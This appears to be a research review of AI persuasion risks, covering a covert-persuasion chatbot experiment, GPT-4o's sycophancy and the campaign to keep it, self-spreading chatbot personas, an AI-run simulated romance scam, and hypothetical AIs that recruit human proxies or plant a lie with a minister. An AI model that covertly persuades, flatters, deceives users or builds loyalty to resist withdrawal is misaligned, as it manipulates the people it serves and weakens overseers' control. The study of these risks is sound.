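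One of the harms was to trust, and it didn't depend on whether anyone changed their mind. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. The team reported that no user ever raised the suspicion that an AI wrote its comments, but Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, by Alpert and Adams's count. An operator who wanted millions of conversations instead of 1,500 would have to evade such detection for much longer.

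### How many people a mass campaign would change

A simple formula shows what separate conversations can add up to:

people changed = people reached × share who engage × effect × share of effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people, 1% of them have a real conversation with its chatbot, the chat moves support by 5 percentage points, and 40% of that effect remains a month later. These assumptions, chosen to be plausible, give 100,000 conversations, 5,000 changed minds at the end of the chat, and 2,000 a month later.

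| Change to one assumption | People changed | Compared with the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | |
| Reach rises from 10 million to 130 million | 26,000 | 13 times |
| Engagement rises from 1% to 60% | 120,000 | 60 times |
| Effect rises from 5 to 20 points | 8,000 | 4 times |
| Lasting share rises from 40% to 100% | 5,000 | 2.5 times |

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the answer, but engagement matters most because it starts low and has so much room to rise. A chatbot as persuasive as the best in the laboratory would change only 8,000 people's minds if 99% of the audience scrolled past it.

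The 1% is realistic for advertising. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 3,600 people in the US and UK how they would judge political outreach by AI, and warns that dislike of AI campaigners could limit exposure further. Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect, based on their petition experiments, that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all.

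A company that already has users doesn't face this bottleneck. The 60% comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which a chatbot tried to bring up a universal basic income in ordinary chats. It had done this with a third of its users after five weeks and with 60% by the end, after the researchers added prompts steering people towards economic topics. With 10 million users and the other assumptions unchanged, such a chatbot would change 120,000 people.

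But the terms are not independent, because someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet may be easy to reach but hard to persuade. The covert persuasion in that experiment also barely shifted opinions. If the effect were half a point instead of five, the total would drop to 12,000, which is still six times what the advertiser got.

By the same arithmetic, if 1% of the people an advertiser reached started a conversation, the advertiser would have to reach 500 million people to get the five million conversations that might decide a close election. The owner of a popular chatbot would already have access to that many conversations, and so would anyone who could secretly alter the chatbot's answers.

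### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much it would cost to change one person's mind. Their chatbot and a campaign-style video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher after a month. They counted each person in those lasting 5 points as one vote, and tried three ways to find people to talk to.

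| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey platform | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because the researchers assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive outside the survey, but only 1% of the video's. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%. If both kept 14% of their effect, the video would cost about $7 per voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530.

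That discount is probably too harsh on the chatbot, since a person who types replies is at least paying attention. But both assumptions favoured the chatbot, and the researchers still concluded that AI did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning. The chatbot's reach was also limited. The survey platform had about 110,000 active users in the US, enough to win 5,500 votes, while a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000.

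The models in that work date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues had a roughly 50% larger effect on the same tuition question. If the larger effect lasts equally well, the cost per voter falls by a third. The share of people who ignore the advertisement stays the same.

### When small shifts become dangerous

Two thousand votes can decide a presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But if a campaign had reached 10 million Americans at random and converted 2,000 of them, only roughly 120 of those converts would have lived in Florida, because the state had about 6% of the population. Someone therefore has to choose the right state to target. That takes planning, but anyone who reads opinion polls can do it without an autonomous AI.

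Opponents can also use the same tools. If two parties run equally good chatbots with equally large audiences, their effects on the vote should mostly cancel out. However, in the 2026 comparison, GPT-5 moved 21 in 100 people when it argued for the liberal side of an issue and 12 in 100 when it argued for the conservative side. If each side held 100,000 conversations and 40% of the effect lasted, the liberal side would come out about 3,600 people ahead. The difference could come from the choice of issues or from the people in the two groups, since each group started on the side opposite the one GPT-5 argued for.

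Opposing persuasive efforts can't cancel each other out when only one persuader has access to the audience. A political party can answer a rival's advertisements with its own, but it can't put its arguments into a chatbot that someone else owns.

It also fails when the danger comes from a few extreme responses. Suppose, again with an invented number, that one conversation in 10,000 leads someone to join a violent group. The 100,000 conversations in the example would produce ten recruits, and a rival group with its own chatbot would add ten more. Measuring the average effect would reveal almost nothing about these people. An experiment with 1,000 participants would have a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the chatbot would look harmless.

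### Nudging crowds and getting particular people to act

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that shifting a population's average opinion is a different skill from getting a particular person to do a particular thing. There is good evidence that AI can do the first, but far less that it can make one chosen official leak a document or dismiss an adviser, and producing more small shifts in opinion doesn't give it that ability.

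The usual reply is that a persuader often doesn't care who acts. If any of 5,000 employees could leak the document, and one in 1,000 would agree after a chat, chatting with all of them should find about five who would. The chatbot doesn't have to be good at persuading any particular person. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since the chats worked mostly by prompting people who were already sympathetic.

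This reply holds only when targets are interchangeable. A country has only one finance minister, and a method that works on one person in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of working on him.

Even when targets are interchangeable, someone has to identify who responded and follow up. Sometimes this is unnecessary or automatic. A fraud victim sends the money during the chat, and a voter needs no follow-up. The petition signers left contact details and agreed to receive updates, so an ordinary web form separated the responders from everyone else. On r/ChangeMyView, deltas publicly record who changed their mind and which argument persuaded them. The Zurich team's software could already profile posters, and a less scrupulous operator could have contacted the persuadable ones again.

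An employee who is willing to leak a document may still hesitate, want reassurance and need instructions over several weeks. The many separate conversations then become a sustained campaign aimed at a handful of people. This is hardly an obstacle to misuse, because one human can handle five willing employees, and the AI has already held the many conversations that no human had time for. A misaligned AI with no human partner would have to follow up itself, which would again require long-horizon autonomy. It would also have to find out that the five exist, and a model whose chats share no memory can't do that unless other software collects the replies.

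## An eight-week field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot

People return to popular chatbots without anyone following up with them, so small nudges might add up over weeks of ordinary use. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026.

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Each got a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks the researchers paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips, and average trust in it rose slightly. They then assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

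- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against each person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- The control group (1,106) had the same assistant without the hidden instruction.
- The one-off group (632) also had the ordinary assistant, and then one openly persuasive chat about a basic income as part of the final survey.

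The stealth assistant could bring up a basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. It then added one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about work and money. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

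Even so, the assistant had few chances to bring up a basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. When the subject came up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. By a rough calculation, the average member of the stealth group saw about 120 words on a basic income in eight weeks, little more than half of what a single open chat contained.

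### How far opinions moved

The final survey asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Participants answered each question on a five-point scale. About 81% of each group responded, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

| Measure | One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
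|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,406 | 2,566 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.49 points | 0.05 points |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| 95% confidence interval, in standard deviations | 0.305 to 0.412 | −0.000 to 0.069 |
| Shift on the $1,500 question, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread, was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. The open chat's effect is equivalent to half of people moving one step, for instance from neutral to somewhat in favour, and the covert effect is equivalent to one person in twenty doing so.

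The covert treatment probably had a real but very small effect. Its confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from zero to about a tenth of a point, and even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the open chat's effect. The researchers had predicted the direction of the shift in advance and tested only for that direction, and the covert effect was statistically significant by this test.

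Even a shift that small could matter to someone who controls a popular chatbot. But the interval for the $1,500 question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment can't show that the covert arguments would have won any votes.

The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference between the two methods. People in the one-off group answered right after the chat, while someone in the stealth group might have last seen an argument weeks before. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open chat's effect lasted. Other studies give mixed evidence on how long such effects last. In the contests with champion debaters, most of the AI's effect was gone after five to ten months, while *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026)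 reports shifts in moral judgement that persisted for at least two weeks.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

In a separate test, open conversations with DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved people's views on a basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, so weak models don't explain the result.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the result either, because a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when people discuss the relevant subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with their assistants, some of which covertly argued that social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced version, the covert version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and almost nothing after nine.

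The stealth assistant had less effect than the open chat partly because it had few openings to make its argument. Among people who got the argument because they were in the stealth group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole group but only about a fifth of the open chat's effect. More exposure didn't clearly increase the effect. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third averaged about 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but their views changed no more. That difference in exposure is too small to show much about what twenty conversations would do.

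Some of the effect may also have worn off before the survey. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. Which group people fell into depended on how they happened to use the assistant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Resistance looks like a weaker explanation. The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But people in the open chat were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they changed their minds much more. Still, discovering a slant in a trusted tool may annoy people more than an argument in a survey does.

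That leaves dilution and inattention, which the data can't separate. Someone who has asked for help with a household budget might skip the sentence about a basic income, or read it and find a single sentence unconvincing. The researchers didn't measure what people remembered. Randomly varying the length of the covert argument would help separate the two explanations, as would asking people afterwards what the assistant had told them.

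In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's superhuman results in persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world. A plausible reason is that few conversations give a chatbot an opening to persuade. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the elections were weeks away and the sample was more politically engaged than voters in general.

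### When people catch the persuader out

Repetition can even reduce an AI's influence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten quiz questions for money while a partner tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. People chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by roughly one point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3 began about seven points ahead of the humans and lost 0.8 points per question, while the humans' success rate stayed level.

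The decline was clear only when the AI argued for wrong answers. After people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance did not change significantly after people resisted a human partner in the same way. This analysis was exploratory, and participants answered all ten questions in one sitting, so it is weak evidence about influence over weeks. The result fits the idea that each contact gives people another chance to find out that the persuader is unreliable.

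A planner could respond to this by telling the truth nine times and saving the lie for the question that mattered. Claude couldn't do that, because Liu and colleagues decided at random when it had to mislead. Protecting one's credibility over time is a real advantage of planning, and the coupling claim correctly includes it. But any human operator could also supply this strategy by instructing the chatbot to be honest until the last day.

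AI influence does not always wane over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed possible fake news with an AI over a month, and their measured rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. However, a direct comparison of the first and last weeks found no statistically significant difference.

### Memory, closeness and a simulated romance scam

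Persistent memory by itself seems to add little to a product's influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. People felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to take its advice, but closeness grew just as fast without memory. In a test at the end, memory also didn't increase the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. They may have accepted a somewhat larger number of plausible ones, and they disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, but both findings come from exploratory analyses. The model had no hidden goal, so the experiment can't show how useful the same information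 would be to a manipulator.

Attachment might matter more than memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults had short weekday chats for four weeks with versions of one model that ranged from cold to very warm. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and by more with warmer versions, even though people found the warm versions less engaging over time. The study did not test whether this attachment could be used to change people's opinions. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) records 770 Italians debating a fixed topic with a model once a week for four weeks, but it had no control group, so we can't tell what the debates changed.

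The experiment closest to a real campaign imitates a romance scam, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. Both partners worked from a seven-day agenda that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks. Software gave the AI summaries of previous days and restarted the conversation after long silences. By the end, the volunteers trusted the AI significantly more than the human. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

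With 22 people, that difference is ten installations versus four. Another ten volunteers had dropped out, the two partners recommended different apps, and participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training and no bonus for success, so the result is a poor guide to how much better an AI would be than an experienced criminal. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

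The experiment is much better evidence about where continuity can come from. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which could do little extended work on their own. People wrote the week's plan, and ordinary software handled memory and timing. That was enough for the chatbot to keep up a false identity for seven days and get nearly half of the volunteers to do what it asked.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff followed scripts to find targets and win their trust. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and senior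 staff took over to extract the money. These criminals could already plan weeks ahead and wanted AI to reduce the cost of conversations with targets.

### Exposure without a campaign

The covert chatbot had eight weeks of contact with its users, but it did not run a sustained campaign. Its instruction never changed, it had no plan that spanned conversations, and it didn't test which arguments worked on whom. Only the researchers adapted anything, by changing the platform when too few openings for persuasion arose.

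The small effect weakens the simplest version of the third route, in which daily use of a slanted product is enough to build up strong influence. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign of growth, although much of the exposure came late. Defenders of the coupling claim can fairly say they would expect this result, since continuity without planning achieved little.

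But the result doesn't show that the covert chatbot fell short because it lacked autonomy. The open chat involved no more autonomy and had about ten times the effect in a few minutes. A company could tell its chatbot to argue openly and at length every week without the AI having to plan anything, although users might well leave. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a model trained to predict users' preferences rated them lower than the covert ones. Nobody has tested weeks of open advocacy, or covert advocacy by a companion that users love, as some loved GPT-4o. Views on a basic income were already fairly loosely held, but it might be even easier to win support for an unknown candidate for local office.

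A three-group comparison that would settle the matter is also missing. One group's assistant would have the fixed instruction from this experiment, another's would follow an eight-week plan written by a person, and the third's would make and revise its own plan for each user. If only the third assistant moved opinions much, the coupling claim would have good experimental support. If the second did too, the romance-scam result would seem less likely to be a quirk of its very small sample.

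## GPT-4o and the users who campaigned to keep it

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Thousands of people campaigned for months to stop OpenAI from retiring it. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no instructions to persuade people, unlike the covert chatbot, which did and had little effect on them. The campaign is probably the clearest real case of lasting influence that nobody planned, but it may not show influence at all, since people also campaign for products they simply like.

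### Removal, return and retirement

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory to draw on all of a user's past conversations, in addition to the saved notes it already used, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that paying customers got the feature first and free users got it from 3 June.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day. The most flattering version therefore lasted only a few days, and it isn't the one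 users later campaigned to keep.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who lost workflows that depended on the old model and others who felt bereaved. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, because newer models had become warmer and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, and some of these users tried to recreate the model through the version that OpenAI still sold to software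 developers.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. The campaigners were persistent but few compared with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT already had in April 2025.

### Why people kept coming back

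These users opened the app themselves, often every day, and found a chatbot with a familiar personality and a record of earlier chats.

GPT-4o's personality seems to have mattered more to these users than their saved history with it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. One user with a companion called Rui insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". ChatGPT's memory belongs to the user's account and not to a particular model, so Rui's history should have survived the switch to GPT-5, but the way he talked had changed.

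Wu's figures also support this. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or emotional continuity and 31% mentioned its conversational style, but only 11% mentioned personalised help or shared history. A language model sorted the posts into these categories, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 11% and the other two figures is large.

An experiment by Kirk and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and Oxford supports this reading. They randomly varied whether a model could see a person's earlier chats. People rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but access had little effect on their attachment. Even when the model had no stored history, people thought its warmer versions had adapted to them more.

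The training that produced such a personality also needed no long-term plan. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The users who tried the new version before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

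OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up rewards a single reply, and a model trained on many millions of them can become very pleasant to talk to, even if no person or AI set out to build relationships with users.

### Trials of emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment with GPT-4o by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to chat with it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week, and people chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum.

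Participants who chatted longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more. And because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, there is no way to tell how ChatGPT affected the average person's loneliness.

In the randomised comparisons, people who talked to an expressive, emotionally engaging voice became slightly less dependent than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point for the same amount of use. Making a chatbot more human-like doesn't necessarily make it harder to give up.

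Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth directly, so their results are better evidence of cause. People felt about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, at the end of conversations with warm versions than with cold ones. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth and lower when the model was effusive. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth where attachment peaked.

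At the end of the month, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. About 23% came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Compared with cold models, warm models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The conversations did not make people healthier or less lonely.

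The model, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024, so an AI can create attachment without long-horizon autonomy, at least in a minority of users. OpenAI treats such attachment as a defect. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

### Delusions and self-spreading personas

Some of the harm is documented. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responds to a *New York Times* investigation of how chatbot answers sent people "spiraling", and families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. These cases concern identifiable people, but they can't show how common such harm is or who would have become ill anyway.

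The evidence about users who spread AI personas is much more anecdotal. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. In the typical story, a user comes to believe that a conscious being has awakened in ChatGPT, gives it a name and starts posting its writings. Much of the text is about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Some users then publish "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", which are files for recreating a particular persona in another model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to some project of this kind.

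Lopez traced most cases to GPT-4o. She found almost none before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, too early for either the wider memory or the flattering update to have caused it. She mainly suspects another update, from 27 March. She considers actual psychosis the exception, and the people affected often had a history of mental illness, heavy drug use or an interest in mysticism. Since she looked only at people who posted in public, her collection doesn't show how many users had such an experience, or how many had it and dismissed it.

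Lopez thinks it more likely that most of the pattern arose without intent, though it might look as if the personas were recruiting. *Persona Parasitology* explains how this could happen by separating what a persona intends from how well the pattern around it spreads. If only some personas produce text that users like to copy into other chats, those personas become more common, even if no model has a goal beyond the current reply.

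A reader of Lopez's essay objected to calling this parasitism, because the users may sincerely believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make posting its prompts misguided charity. Describing Christianity as an infection, without mentioning what Christians believe, would explain very little about it. Lopez answered that the personas had often also inflated their users' sense of importance. The two accounts are compatible, since a user's beliefs can explain why they post a prompt, while copying explains which prompts are still around a month later.

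### Did the model cause the campaign?

In August 2025 an OpenAI employee known as roon received many private messages asking for GPT-4o's return and wrote that many were "clearly written by 4o", in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). People who use ChatGPT to write a complaint to their landlord would naturally use it to write one to OpenAI, so the messages don't show that GPT-4o was lobbying for its own survival. Only the users' chats could settle whether the user or the model first suggested writing to OpenAI, and nobody seems to have published a systematic study of those chats.

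Users also resented losing their choice of model, which is a more ordinary explanation for much of the protest. In Lai's sample, 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it as a tool, but most did neither. Among posts that called the change forced or imposed, 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The 52% figure rests on only 31 posts, but Wu also found appeals to users' rights in 29% of the posts that gave a reason. People have organised to save TikTok as well, though it has no personality for users to become attached to.

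Still, GPT-4o's character must have contributed. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, but it singled out GPT-4o for an explanation because users had fought so hard to keep it. They described a friend who understood them, and some credited the model with saving them from depression. In a press release, the #keep4o community compared the model's benefits to those of antidepressants, citing a survey of 604 users that campaigners helped to run. The survey is good evidence that these users were devoted to GPT-4o, but poor evidence that it cured them. GPT-4o had also been the default for longer than any of its successors, so more people had time to get used to it.

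The model most likely caused the campaign only in the sense that a popular television series causes a petition against its cancellation. Its training gave it a manner that people valued, and they fought to keep it. This can still be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a popular model might then hesitate to remove it. In this case, paying customers won a six-month delay, which affected the company's decision but did not come close to controlling it.

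### Human proxies and rallying points

An AI that wanted power could deliberately use such loyalty. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it would not need to take over a country itself, because it could help ambitious people do so. The AI would support many such people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. The essay takes people with chatbot-related delusions as proof that some adults are already easy to recruit.

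This scenario fits the coupling claim well, because choosing proxies, following their careers and shifting support among them for years would take a great deal of long-horizon autonomy, unless a human did it.

One reader of the essay described a version that needs much less. A likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, might win the affection of several talented people. They could then decide on their own to introduce it to a politician, improve its abilities or discredit its critics, and they would trust one another because of their shared attachment. The AI would unite them without planning anything. The campaign for GPT-4o was somewhat similar, since it brought together strangers who had little in common except their attachment to the model.

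The same reader doubted that it would work with the most useful recruits, young engineers and security experts, who seemed hard to charm. Most of the people this reader had seen in love with a chatbot were older, and about four fifths were women. That is only one person's impression, and in Kirk and colleagues' British sample, younger people used AI for company more often.

A bigger difficulty is that being a rallying point doesn't let a model choose what its supporters campaign for. GPT-4o's supporters wanted to keep GPT-4o, and the persona projects mostly promoted personas or rights for AI. Both aims follow from users' attachment to the AI. On other subjects, training for approval moves each user towards whatever that user already likes, so it would tend to make a socialist more socialist and a libertarian more libertarian. Lopez similarly noticed that the few personas hostile to spiral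 mysticism seemed to mirror their users' views. This kind of influence can ruin a life, but there is no reason to expect it to converge on a ballot measure or on one finance minister's adviser.

Someone has to choose the aim, but it doesn't have to be the AI. In the simulated romance scam, people planned the scam and the chatbot wrote the friendly messages. It is not known whether people would support a cause promoted by a chatbot they love if someone else had chosen the cause. A trial could assign people to a warm or a cold model for a month, then have both models recommend the same unfamiliar charity. If the warm model raised much more money, that would show that any operator could use people's attachment to a chatbot to promote the operator's own aims.

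### Trust earned by being useful

An AI might also gain influence over the finance minister without charming him. Suppose it warns him about a flaw in a budget, he ignores the warning, and the flaw does him serious harm, so he starts listening to the AI. Months later it tells him that his adviser of ten years is working against him. It makes this claim among dozens of sound recommendations, and memos that his staff wrote with the same AI appear to confirm it. When he asks for arguments against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest ones. On this view the AI needs no special eloquence, because he trusts its record. A minister who double-checked everything would also fall behind rivals who didn't.

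Sceptics reply that this is deference to competence, not persuasion. Politicians already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have coped. The danger becomes acute only if events move too fast or grow too complicated for leaders to check the advice they get. They would then need an AI adviser they could trust, and testing how well it argues would not show whether they could trust it.

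The sceptics are right about the test. Their point also gives some support to the measurement version of the coupling claim. An AI good enough to advise a minister on everything would probably do well on long tasks too, so an autonomy test might give useful warning.

The minister example gives less support to the claim that dangerous influence requires long-horizon autonomy. The AI can earn the minister's trust through hundreds of separate answers to questions he chose to ask, with no plan connecting them. Only the lie about the adviser has to serve a purpose. An AI that came up with the lie alone would need long-horizon autonomy to carry it out. But a foreign government that had tampered with the model's training could plant the same lie in advance, and the minister would hear it because he regularly asks the AI questions.

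## False claims and owner instructions spread through chatbot answers

Whatever someone manages to get into an AI's answers will reach voters who use it, as well as a minister who consults it every morning. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, the day before the midterm elections, that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Outsiders can reach these people by planting web pages for a chatbot to find, and the chatbot's owner can reach them by changing its instructions. Both get an audience, which most of the covert networks that used Claude and ChatGPT lacked.

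### The fake video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school. The accusation was false. The account had taken the name and likeness of a real former pupil. The next day, he denied everything in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), calling the video "very bad AI" and remembering Talarico as a great teacher.

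Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, partly because accounts that shared the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 fakes, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Governments have publicly attributed the operation to Russian military intelligence, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). In 2024 the operation had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. So people chose the target, the story and the date, and AI probably made the video.

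The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, though the sources it cited did not mention the matter.

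In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, but neither replied to NewsGuard's questions. It is unclear how long their tools kept giving the false answer. Despite the suspension, copies of the video were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

Talarico won (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*), but he might still have lost votes because of the smear. Nobody appears to have measured whether the video or the chatbots' answers changed any votes. The timing was still dangerous because Texans were already voting on the morning when the tools repeated the claim, and a correction that afternoon could not have changed ballots already cast.

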